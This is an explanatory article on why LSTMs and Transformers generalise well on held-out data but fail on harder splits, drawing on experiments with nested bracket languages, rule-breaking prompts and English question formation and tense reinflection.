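# Why neural sequence models generalise well on held-out data but fail on systematically harder test splits

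## What a held-out test measures and what a harder split measures

A neural sequence model takes in a string of symbols, called tokens, and produces either a label or another string. Machine translation systems and chatbots are examples, as are the much smaller networks that researchers train on artificial tasks such as matching brackets or adding numbers. Two designs recur in this research, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the Transformer. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. A Transformer uses attention, in which each position gathers information from other positions by weighted averaging.

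Both designs often score near 100% on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training but drawn from the same distribution as the training set. The same networks often fail on a harder test split, which is designed to differ from the training set, for instance in length, nesting depth or combinations of parts. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Transformer to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10 by writing out every intermediate step, with training solutions limited to 595 tokens. The model got 99.6% of final answers right on held-out expressions whose solutions were between half the limit and the full limit in length. Accuracy fell to 24.5% on solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the limit, and beyond twice the limit it stayed at or below roughly 10%, the rate expected from guessing a digit.

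The dispute over what such a drop means goes back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They argued that a mind that builds both sentences from the same parts would have to show this pattern, whereas a neural network could in principle learn either sentence without the other. They concluded that anyone who proposes networks as a model of thought must explain why people who have one ability also have the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that nobody has yet done so.

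### Training, scoring and the stop symbol

During training, the network receives an input $x$ and the correct output $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, which is small when the correct tokens get high probability. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, and an optimiser shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the task is to give a label, the output is a single token and the procedure is the same.

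Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced the SCAN navigation commands in *Generalization without Systematicity* and used a typical arrangement of two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the command word by word. The decoder begins with a start symbol and emits one action at a time, taking its previous action as the next input. Half of the time during training, the decoder received the correct previous action instead of its own. At test time it receives only its own actions, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step.

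The decoder stops when it emits the end-of-sequence token (EOS), whose probability it learns as it does for any other token. A network trained only on outputs of up to 20 tokens has had no example in which continuing past the twentieth was correct. It could have learned everything else about the task and still stop too soon. Most studies score outputs by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if every token is right, so a 40-token answer missing only its last token scores the same as one that is entirely wrong.

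### How the two architectures read a string

An LSTM carries a vector of numbers, the memory $c_t$, from token to token. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, give the update as

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_{cx}x_t + W_{ch}h_{t-1} + b_c), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

$x_t$ is the current token, $h_t$ is the output at that step, the $W$'s and $b_c$ are weights, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and the previous output. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content to add, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory appears in the output. When the forget gate is near 1, a memory entry can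 last for many steps. The entry can also work as a counter that goes up at one kind of token and down at another. The memory has the same number of entries however long the sequence is.

A Transformer uses attention instead of a running memory updated token by token. At each position $i$, it computes $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector derived from the token at position $j$ and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 over $j$. Each weight depends on how well a query vector at $i$ matches a key vector at $j$. Several layers of attention, with further processing in between, turn the input into a prediction.

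Shuffling the tokens that a position attends to would leave such a weighted average unchanged, so most Transformers add a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. An absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. If the network learns those vectors and no training string runs past position 40, the vector for position 41 keeps its random initial values. A relative encoding instead marks the distance between two tokens, and a longer string introduces distances greater than any in training.

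### What the held-out score estimates

Let $r$ be the rule, a procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task, including inputs unlike those in training. Let $f$ be whatever procedure the trained network in fact computes. Under a distribution $D$ over inputs, its error is

$$R_D(f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) \neq r(x)].$$

Training lowers the average loss on examples drawn from a distribution $P$, and this loss is a smooth stand-in for $R_P(f)$. A held-out test uses fresh examples from $P$ to estimate $R_P(f)$ itself. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 held-out strings, its error under $P$ is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

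Let $S$ be the set of inputs on which $f$ and $r$ disagree. The held-out error is the probability $P(S)$. A harder split draws its inputs from another distribution $Q$, so its error is $Q(S)$. If $Q$ made no input more than, say, three times as likely as $P$ does, $Q(S)$ could be at most three times $P(S)$, and a good held-out score would carry over. But a harder split is designed to contain inputs that $P$ almost never produces, and for those inputs no such limit exists. All of $S$ can lie among them with almost no effect on the training loss or the held-out error. In this sense, a held-out score is in-distribution evidence and a score on a harder split is out-of-distribution evidence.

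Suppose a network must classify strings by whether they have as many a's as b's. A "yes" string such as *abba* always has even length, because two equal counts add up to an even number. Suppose also that every "no" string in the training set happens to have odd length, like *aab*, *b* and *abbbb*. Answering "yes" whenever the length is even is then a heuristic, a procedure that gives the right answer on the training distribution because of a regularity that does not hold in general. The answer does not depend on which letters the string contains, yet it is correct on 100% of held-out strings from the same distribution, and would be even if the held-out set were a thousand times larger.

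A harder test could contain half "yes" strings and half "no" strings of even length, such as *aaab*. The heuristic labels every one of them "yes" and scores 50%. Random guessing would also score about 50%, but it would get about half of each group right, whereas the heuristic gets all the "yes" strings right and all the "no" strings wrong. Scoring each group separately therefore shows a difference that the overall score hides. The regularity in the training data doesn't have to be perfect for the heuristic to do well on held-out data. If one "no" string in a hundred had even length, and half of all strings were "no" strings, the heuristic would still score 99.5%.

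An LSTM can implement either procedure, with one memory entry that counts a's against b's or another that switches sign with each token. The network's inductive bias, its preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well, determines which one training finds. Yang and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that always picks the fitting procedure with the shortest description. If that description takes $k$ bits and there are $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error under $P$ is at most $(k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. For a 1,000-bit procedure and 100,000 examples, the error is at most 0.7% with 95% confidence. This bound holds whether the chosen procedure is the rule or a shorter heuristic. Yang and colleagues call any disagreement between the two outside the training distribution "invisible to the IID bound", where IID means that the examples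 are drawn independently from one distribution.

In the smallest example, the task is to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, and the training set is all binary strings of up to four symbols. A list containing only 01 and 0011 classifies every training string correctly but wrongly rejects 000111. Gradient-based training does not literally search for short descriptions, so the theorem cannot predict what a given LSTM will learn. But it shows that a preference for simplicity, which helps within the training distribution, can lead to a procedure that fails outside it.

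Chance also affects the result, because runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and data order, can learn different solutions. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports a setting in which 47 of 60 runs succeeded on input patterns withheld from training. The mean accuracy was 71.5%, but the runs fell into two clusters, so the mean mostly reflects how many succeeded.

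### Four kinds of harder split

The most common kind of harder split uses test strings longer than any in training, and correct performance on them is called length generalisation. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) connect it with productivity, the open-ended nature of language. Speakers have finite storage but can form sentences without any evident limit. The paper's productivity test trains a model on shorter sequences and evaluates it on longer ones.

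Other splits increase nesting. Sennhauser and Berwick define the depth at any point in a string of brackets as the number of brackets still open there. The strings [][][][] and [[[[]]]] both have eight characters, but the first never exceeds depth one and the second reaches depth four. In natural samples, deeper strings also tend to be longer, so a drop in performance on a depth split is hard to interpret unless its designers held length constant.

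A third way to make a test harder is to recombine familiar parts. Success on such a test is called compositional generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues call the corresponding notion systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts and rules. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". They test this by combining two words that never occur together in training, although the rest of the data makes the combination plausible. They add that any model that handles unseen sequences must be recombining parts somehow, so the open question is whether it uses the parts and rules that generated the data.

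Test sets also differ in how unfamiliar their new combinations are. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) revive a scale that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity requires only that a model handle familiar words in positions they have occupied in other sentences, while strong systematicity requires it to handle words in positions they have never occupied, including in embedded clauses. A model can pass a test of weak systematicity and fail a test of strong systematicity, though both tests might be called "compositional".

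Finally, a split can keep length, depth and vocabulary the same but break a regularity that held in training, so that relying on a surface cue gives wrong answers. The even-length "no" strings do this, and so do tests of English question formation in which two rules fit all the training sentences. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varied how strongly particular tokens went with particular roles in training, then reversed the pairing at test. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens generalised well when training had no such bias and failed on the reversed prompts when the bias was total. Models with a larger vocabulary generalised well at every level of bias. What a network learns therefore depends on the variety of its training data as well as on the cues available.

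### Two explanations and a third possibility

One explanation of the gap is that the network learned the rule but something else prevents it from applying the rule, such as a stop symbol that comes too early or a position vector that training never adjusted. If so, removing the obstacle should restore accuracy without further training on the task. Misleading cues in strings of ordinary length and depth should also not reduce accuracy, because the obstacle is absent there.

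The rival explanation is that the network learned a heuristic that happens to fit the training distribution. If so, removing obstacles should help little, and the network's errors should match the heuristic's answers on short strings as much as on long ones. Adding training examples that contradict the heuristic should also change the result.

Sennhauser and Berwick conclude from their LSTM's failure to generalise that it had not learned the correct rules. This assumes that a model that has learned a rule will always apply it correctly. Vegner and colleagues argue that we cannot take this for granted. A model that fails a well-designed test may lack the right internal representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them, and they think only inspecting the network's internals can show which.

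A network may also fail because it makes errors while carrying out a correct procedure. Fodor and Pylyshyn took a similar view of people. They held that people's knowledge of a language is unbounded but that memory and attention limit its use, and they cited as evidence that people can do better with more time or with pencil and paper. If each step of a network's procedure goes wrong independently with probability 0.001, the network gets a 20-step problem right 98% of the time, a 200-step problem 82% of the time and a 1,000-step problem 37% of the time. Accuracy declines smoothly as problems get longer, and the decline need not begin at the edge of the training range.

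The arithmetic results of Yang and colleagues rule out independent errors at a constant rate per step. At a constant rate, a model with 99.6% accuracy in the longest training bin would still be about 98.8% accurate on solutions three times as long. They measured 24.5% on solutions no more than three times the shortest length in that bin, so errors became much more frequent beyond the training lengths. The model may have learned a heuristic, or it may have learned a rule that it fails to execute correctly at unfamiliar positions.

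Experiments with large language models suggest different causes of failure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt told the model to assume "true", scan from left to right, and switch to "false" at a counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. The result shows that a model can have a rule available and still fail to carry it out, although a rule described in a prompt differs from one learned in training. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) had models continue sequences governed by a transition rule and found that adherence to the rule became fairly stable after the early part of the output. It attributes many failures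 more to getting the rule wrong at the outset than to a gradual collapse later.

A failure on *shorter* outputs can help rule out some explanations. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a Transformer that Lake and Baroni had trained in 2023 on many small artificial languages, in which function words produced outputs of two to eight items. The model could learn a new word meaning "repeat this $n$ times" for $n$ from 2 to 8. It failed at 9, which a limit on length could explain, but it also failed at 1. Repeating something once takes less memory and fewer steps than repeating it eight times, so neither a shortage of memory nor accumulated errors can explain that failure. It might have contributed that the model had never had to produce a stop symbol so early.

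## Matching brackets: does an LSTM learn the grammar?

Sennhauser and Berwick tested LSTMs on strings of square and curly brackets. A string in their language is a sequence of one or more pairs, and each pair is either empty, like `[]` or `{}`, or contains another such string. So `[{}]{}` belongs to the language and `[{]}` does not, because the square bracket closes while the curly one inside it is still open. A set of correctly nested bracket strings is called a Dyck language.

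Counting the open brackets is enough when there is only one kind of bracket, but not when there are two. The prefixes `[{` and `{[` contain the same brackets, but if the next symbol is a closing bracket, it must be `}` after the first prefix and `]` after the second. A correct procedure therefore has to remember the order of the open brackets. It usually does this with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The procedure adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack. When it reaches a closing bracket, it checks that the top item matches and removes that item.

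The two-bracket language has a special place among context-free languages, whose grammars replace one symbol at a time with a string, whatever stands around it. Programming languages have grammars of this kind, and linguists have long used them to model human languages. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved in 1963 that every context-free language $L$ can be written as

$$L = h(D_n \cap R).$$

$D_n$ is the Dyck language with $n$ kinds of bracket. $R$ is a regular language, which a machine with a fixed number of states can check, and $h$ replaces each bracket with a string of ordinary symbols. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) show in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* that two kinds of bracket can encode any number of kinds. They give each kind a binary code and write the code in brackets. With four kinds, for example, the second opening bracket becomes `([` and its partner the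 mirror image `])`, so strings become twice as long and twice as deep.

An LSTM that matched two kinds of bracket perfectly would therefore handle the part of a context-free language that needs a stack. It would still have to learn $R$ and $h$ for each language, so matching brackets would be only a first step towards learning context-free grammars in general.

### The task and the splits

Sennhauser and Berwick generated one million strings of 100 characters and used half for training and half for testing. The LSTM reads a string until just before a closing bracket and predicts whether that bracket is square or curly. Guessing is right half the time. The network never has to predict whether a bracket should close or whether the string may end.

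If the next bracket after the prefix `[{[]}{}` closes the first one, six characters lie between the two. Sennhauser and Berwick call this number the distance. The embedded depth, here three, is the largest number of brackets open at once while the network reads those characters. The stack procedure gives the right answer without using either number, so a network that follows it should do equally well at every distance and depth that its memory can hold.

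On the ordinary held-out test, an LSTM with 50 hidden units, which are the entries of its memory vector, made 0.38% errors. About 20 units were enough for 1%. Sennhauser and Berwick then trained new networks on only some distances or depths and tested them on the rest, in three ways:

- Regular interpolation used distances of 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on for training, or only odd depths.
- Random interpolation used a random half of the distances or depths.
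- Extrapolation used only distances below 11, or only depths below 13.

Networks with about 10 hidden units generalised best. Under regular interpolation, their error on left-out distances was on average 5.4 times their error on the distances used in training. The ratio for depth was 5.9. Networks with many more units did worse, with ratios between 8.1 and 14.3. Under random interpolation and extrapolation, the networks generalised much worse or not at all. Random variation in the initial weights does not explain the gap, because in 100 runs of the distance test, the best accuracy on left-out distances was below almost every accuracy on the distances used in training.

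These ratios sound worse than the underlying error rates, which Sennhauser and Berwick plot but do not state. If a large network's error on the trained distances was close to the 0.38% of the ordinary test, ratios of 8.1 to 14.3 mean its error on left-out values was roughly 3% to 5%. A 10-unit network has a higher error on the trained distances. If that error was 2%, a ratio of 5.4 gives about 11% on left-out values. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks were probably less reliable under regular interpolation but still much better than chance.

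Regular interpolation is the most informative of the three splits. A distance of 8 lies between the trained distances 6 and 10, so string length and unfamiliar positions cannot explain extra errors there. Errors that build up over many steps cannot explain them either, since the network would then make more errors at distance 10 than at 8. With training distances of 2, 6 and 10, however, the matching bracket is always 3, 7 or 11 characters before the one to be predicted. A network that ignored the brackets 5 and 9 characters back would do just as well in training. The higher error on left-out distances suggests that the networks relied partly on such regularities, as the heuristic explanation predicts.

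### What the network keeps in memory

Sennhauser and Berwick used a method called probing to find out what the LSTM had stored. They froze its weights and trained a second, smaller network to recover facts about the input from its internal state. If the second network succeeds, the state contains that information in some usable form.

Once a bracket closes, the pair and everything inside it no longer matter for later predictions and can be forgotten. In a 20-unit LSTM, the probe recovered the type of the fourth-to-last character with less than 1.8% error if that bracket was still open, and with 33% error if it was no longer relevant, compared with 50% for guessing. About ten characters back, the probe could no longer recover irrelevant brackets at all.

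A stack would produce this pattern, but a simpler procedure can also produce it at short range. Whether the fourth-to-last bracket is still open depends only on the three characters after it. A network could learn the few patterns that close a bracket within three characters without learning a general method for longer stretches.

The probe recovered depth poorly: its estimate was off by 7.04 on average with 2 hidden units and by 1.34 with 50. This is evidence against a stack that keeps each open bracket in a separate place in memory, since adding up the occupied places would give the depth. The network could still have a stack that packs several brackets into the digits of a single number. The depth probe, which has one simple layer, might fail to recover the depth from that number even though the information is there.

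The amount of memory the networks needed is a further reason to doubt that they learned the grammar. Sennhauser and Berwick measured the distance and depth that networks of each size could handle with at most 5% error, and found that the number of hidden units needed grew exponentially with both. They compare this with a theoretical result that memory can grow more slowly than the length of the string. That result is for recognising whether a complete string is well nested, which is easier than naming every closing bracket along the way. But even naming the brackets takes only one bit of stack memory per open bracket, or at most 50 bits for a string of 100 characters, which is far slower growth than exponential.

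They think the extra units help during training. They found that the starting weights mattered a great deal, and they suspect that small networks get stuck in poor solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. If so, the memory demand reflects how hard the task is to learn and is only weak evidence of which procedure a successful network learns.

### Counting with one kind of bracket

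Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs on 10,000 strings of one kind of bracket, each 2 to 50 characters long. At every position the network had to predict the full set of characters that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. All ten runs scored 100% on held-out strings of the same lengths. On strings of 52 to 100 characters, nine runs scored 100% and the tenth made one mistake in 5,000 strings. In another experiment, a network with a single hidden unit learned the task by using its memory value as a counter.

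Suzgun and colleagues then tested LSTMs on two versions of a task with two kinds of bracket. In the first, each kind had to balance separately but the two could overlap, so `([)]` was allowed. Two counters solve this version. In the second, the brackets had to nest properly. They generated the strings for both versions from the same nested grammar and gave the LSTMs four hidden units in both cases, so the versions differed in which characters counted as possible next. After `([`, for example, either bracket can close in the counting version, but only `]` can close in the nested version.

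In the counting version, the median LSTM scored 100% on held-out strings and 99.35% on longer ones. In the nested version, the best run reached 48.24% on held-out strings and 1.46% on longer ones. Training accuracy was no higher than 52.13%, so these networks failed to learn even the training task, and four units may have been too few.

Suzgun and colleagues also show how easily a network can pass a bracket test by counting. They trained a four-unit LSTM to predict only the last closing bracket of a nested string, and it reached perfect accuracy on the training and test sets. When only the last character is missing, just one opening bracket is unmatched, and two counters are enough to determine its kind. The trained network's state looked like a complicated form of counting. Sennhauser and Berwick's task is harder to solve by counting, because several brackets of both kinds may be open when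 the network has to answer.

### How few units a stack needs

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, studied what an LSTM can represent, regardless of what training would find. They worked out by hand the weights of an LSTM that handles all strings with $k$ kinds of bracket and at most $m$ open at once. It needs $3m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - m$ hidden units, which is $2m$ for two kinds of bracket.

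The construction divides the memory into $m$ slots, one for each level of nesting, and works the stack with the three gates:

1. At an opening bracket, the input gate opens only at the first free slot and the network writes the type of the bracket there. The forget gate stays at 1, so the other slots keep their contents.
2. At a closing bracket, the forget gate drops to 0 at the last occupied slot and erases it.
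3. The output gate lets through only the last occupied slot, and from this the network reads off which kind of bracket may close next.

The distance between an opening bracket and its match doesn't matter, because a bracket can stay in its slot for ten steps or ten thousand. The method also needs few units even when the vocabulary is large. With 100,000 kinds of bracket and a depth of three, it needs 150 units, whereas a network with a separate unit for every possible situation would need about $10^{20}$.

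Hewitt and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. If each of $d$ units stores $p$ bits, the memory has at most $2^{dp}$ states. There are $k^m$ different stacks of depth $m$, and the network must tell them all apart, so

$$d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}.$$

An LSTM of fixed size and precision has finite memory, so it cannot learn a rule that works at every nesting depth, however it is trained. The fair question is whether it has learned a rule that works up to the limit of its memory. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this is also the relevant question for human language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

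This limits what the extrapolation test in depth can show. Sennhauser and Berwick plot extrapolation errors for networks with 10 hidden units, tested at depths of 13 and above. With 10 units, the slot method reaches a depth of only 5, and it needs 26 units for a depth of 13. Ten ordinary computer numbers can hold far more than 13 bits, so the lower bound does not make the task impossible, but a network would have to pack several brackets into each number and unpack them without error. A 10-unit LSTM could follow the stack procedure at small depths and run out of usable memory at large ones. A lack of memory does not explain the failure on left-out depths *between* the trained ones.

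Sennhauser and Berwick dismissed limited memory as a cause because an LSTM with 50 hidden units has 11,200 trainable weights, each of which can store several bits. But the weights store the learned procedure. The network has to store the brackets of the current string in its hidden units, and the networks that generalised best on the splits had only about 10 hidden units.

### What training finds

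Constructing a network by hand does not show that training will find a similar solution, so Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of exactly the sizes their formula gives. They used 2, 8, 32 and 128 kinds of bracket and maximum depths of 3 and 5. The test strings were up to twice as long as the longest training string but nested no more deeply. With 20 million tokens of training data, every network predicted the type of closing brackets with an error below 0.01%. The network for two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 5 had 10 hidden units, about the size that generalised best on Sennhauser and Berwick's splits.

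Memorising stacks cannot explain this. With 128 kinds of bracket and a depth of 5, there are over 34 billion possible stacks, and the training data contained about 0.03% of them. Only 31% of the stacks in the test strings had occurred in training. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned something like a stack, but did not look inside the networks to check.

Their training data also made some heuristics useless. They chose the lengths so that the longest training strings would, on average, go from no open brackets to the maximum depth and back at least three times. A network that remembered only a string's first bracket in order to close the last would therefore get many predictions wrong. The networks also learned to predict every character, whereas Sennhauser and Berwick's learned to predict only closing brackets. The training data had no gap in the middle of its range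 of distances. Any of these differences could explain why one group of LSTMs generalised and the other did not, since no experiment here changes them one at a time.

Longer strings are also easier for a stack to handle than deeper ones, because a longer string requires only more of the same operations if its depth stays within the training range. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) reports that LSTMs generalised to much longer strings when training and test strings had the same depth limit, and that performance fell gradually as test strings got deeper. LSTMs trained without a stop symbol can close brackets in strings ten times longer than their training strings.

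Bernardy (2018) found a similar difference in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, which used five kinds of bracket and a task almost identical to Sennhauser and Berwick's. He trained networks on strings of 10 characters. On strings of 18 characters, the LSTM's accuracy was at least 88% at every position, compared with 20% for guessing. When he wrapped the test strings in five extra pairs of brackets, standard recurrent networks stayed well above chance but far from perfect. These figures are somewhat inflated because he kept the version of each network that scored best on the test data.

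Bernardy also built a recurrent unit with a stack as its memory. The network still had to learn when to add an item, remove one or do nothing. Trained on the same strings, it made no errors at the new depths as long as its stack had enough room. The number of learned weights did not depend on the size of the stack, so one could train the network with a small stack and test it with a larger one. The training strings therefore contained enough information to find the rule. The LSTM lacked an inductive bias towards that rule, or enough memory to apply it at new depths.

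These results support a narrower conclusion than Sennhauser and Berwick's. Their networks had learned procedures that depended on distance and depth, although the grammar's rules depend on neither. But the claim that an LSTM cannot learn the rules of such a grammar is too strong when depth is limited, because Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs that behaved as the rules require on strings twice as long as those in training. None of these studies repeated the test with left-out distances on networks trained like those of Hewitt and colleagues, which would be the most direct way to settle whether those networks had learned the stack procedure.

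### Prompts that break one rule

Earlier experiments grouped tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machinery needed to recognise them, and tested networks on longer inputs. Longer and deeper strings are still correct strings. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) instead gave networks prompts that no correct string could begin with. It treated each language as a combination of two rules, broke one in the prompt, and checked whether the network's continuation still obeyed the other.

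For nested brackets, one rule covered the square brackets and the other covered the round ones. A prompt beginning with `)[` has already broken the rule for round brackets, but the square ones can still match. The comparison included LSTMs, Transformers and Mamba, a state space model. Like an LSTM, a state space model carries a fixed-size state from token to token, but it updates the state differently. The table gives the share of continuations that obeyed the unbroken rule, averaged over five random seeds.

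| | Nested brackets, correct prompt | Nested brackets, broken prompt | Overlapping brackets, broken prompt | Even number of a's, broken prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.1% | 54.3% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Mamba | 69.7% | 64.4% | 68.4% | 59.1% |
| Transformer | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 44.5% |
| Random tokens | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 50.0% |

The LSTM's results fit those of Suzgun and colleagues. When brackets may overlap, each kind needs only its own counter, so an error with round brackets need not disturb the count of square ones. Nested brackets require a single stack that holds both kinds, and a closing bracket with no partner can cause errors in everything that follows. The LSTM's 54.3% is a mean over seeds that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The Transformer did best on nested brackets and worst on the even-number task, so no architecture was best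 on every task. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy each network reached, so all these figures are optimistic.

A low score on a broken prompt is weak evidence that a network has not learned the grammar. Nothing in the training data determines what should follow `)[`, and the stack procedure doesn't specify what to do with a closing bracket when the stack is empty. Mészáros and colleagues argue that a rational learner would keep following the simplest rule that fits its training data, but a network could handle every correct string perfectly and still continue a broken prompt differently. The Transformer's 98% is more informative, because it shows that the network could keep applying one rule after the prompt had broken the other.

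## Forming English questions when the training data fit two rules

English turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a verb such as *does* or *can* that accompanies another verb, to the front. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" At least two rules fit this example. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both give the right question for "The newts do see my yak who does fly", because the main verb's auxiliary is the first one in the sentence. They give different questions for "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". The hierarchical rule gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" and the linear rule gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?", which is ungrammatical.

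Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that separate the two rules, yet all learn the hierarchical one. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure. Some linguists dispute the claim about what children hear. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) tested whether neural networks have such a bias by training them on data with no examples that separate the rules.

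They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each input indicated whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. In training, the sentences to be turned into questions had either no relative clause (such as "who don't fly") or one attached to the object, so both rules gave the right answer. The copying examples also included relative clauses attached to the subject, so the network was trained on such sentences but never on turning them into questions. The held-out set followed the same restrictions, while the harder split contained only questions to be formed from sentences with a relative clause on the subject.

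A network that perfectly follows the linear rule scores 100% on the held-out set and 0% on the harder split. McCoy and colleagues used exact match for the held-out set but scored only the first word on the harder split, because most networks cut sentences short or confused similar words. The first word was nearly always one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, so a low score means the network followed the linear rule. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network could find the right auxiliary in those by matching it to the subject.

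### The same ambiguity in verb tense

A network might learn the hierarchical rule for questions because of something specific to that task, such as which word sequences are common. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a second task, tense reinflection, in which the network changes a sentence from past to present. For example, "My yak swam" becomes "My yak swims". The past form *swam* is the same for singular and plural, so the network must use the other words to determine which present form is correct.

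Here the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun. The two rules always gave the same answer in training, as they do for "My zebra by the yak swam". The harder split contained sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swam", where the hierarchical rule gives *swims* and the linear rule gives *swim*. A network with a general bias towards sentence structure should do well on both tasks.

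### Which architectures followed the hierarchical rule

McCoy and colleagues compared three recurrent networks: the LSTM, a simple recurrent network without gates, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). The GRU has gates like an LSTM but stores a single vector whose values stay between −1 and 1. They trained each network without attention and with each of two kinds of attention, which give the decoder access to the encoder's state for each input word. Location-based attention sets the weight on each state without using the state's contents, while content-based attention takes the contents into account. The table gives medians over 100 runs for eight of the networks.

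| | Questions, held-out (whole sentence) | Questions, harder split (first word) | Tense, harder split (main verb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| LSTM, content-based attention | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 88% | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 77% | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, content-based attention | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Simple network, content-based attention | 100% | 64% | 0% |
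| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 93% | 5% | 5% |
| Tree-based GRU | 96% | 99% | 94% |

Two of the ordinary networks mostly moved the right auxiliary in questions, but both failed completely on tense, so their success on questions did not come from a general bias towards sentence structure. Results also varied with the random seed. Individual runs of the simple network with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90% on the harder questions.

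The gap between the LSTM and the GRU may come from a difference in their ability to count. An LSTM's memory values can grow without limit, so it can easily count words and thereby track linear position. When McCoy and colleagues limited the memory values of an LSTM with location-based attention, its score on the harder questions rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. The counting ability that lets an LSTM balance one kind of bracket may therefore lead it to the wrong rule here.

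The only network that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks received each sentence's correct parse tree, a diagram of which words form phrases and which phrases form larger ones. Its encoder combined the vectors of two neighbouring parts into a vector for their phrase, and repeated this until one vector represented the whole sentence. Its decoder did the reverse, splitting each vector into two until it reached single words. The network got 69% of the harder questions exactly right, while every other network scored close to 0%.

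Further experiments tested the effects of the tree-shaped computation and the information in the trees separately. When McCoy and colleagues gave the same network trees that always branched to the right, whatever the sentence's structure, it scored 5% on questions and 7% on tense. An ordinary GRU trained on text with the correct structure marked by brackets scored 35% and 0%. The network needed both the correct trees and a computation that followed them. The ordered-neurons LSTM, which is given no trees but updates its memory in a way that imitates tree structure, did no better than an ordinary LSTM.

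The tree-based network could still learn the linear rule. When the training data included examples that fit only that rule, both the tree-based network and an ordinary GRU moved the first auxiliary 100% of the time. The tree-based network's success on the ambiguous data therefore reflects an inductive bias that other data could override.

McCoy and colleagues also trained a GRU on both tasks at once, using data that fit both rules for one task and only the hierarchical rule for the other. This improved the score only on tense, from 4% to 99%, and only when the tense sentences also contained auxiliaries. They doubt that the network carried a rule from one task to the other, because the question data included sentences such as "My zebras by the yak do read", which show directly how verbs agree.

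They concluded that a model may need syntactic structure built into its architecture to learn syntax from text as people do. Later experiments with longer training and a different loss are evidence against this.

### Longer training and a loss on every word

Early experiments with Transformers on these tasks also produced the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, kept training Transformers long after held-out accuracy had levelled off, and the hierarchical rule eventually appeared. They called this structural grokking, after grokking, in which a network begins to do well on held-out data long after it has fitted its training data. In structural grokking, held-out accuracy is already near its maximum, and only accuracy on the harder split improves late. Networks of intermediate depth did best.

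Training curves in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) show that every run on the original question data reached 0% accuracy on the harder split after the training loss had stopped falling. At that point, the Transformers had completely adopted the linear rule. Accuracy rose only later, with large swings in many runs. Anyone who stopped training once the held-out score levelled off would have concluded that Transformers learn only the linear rule.

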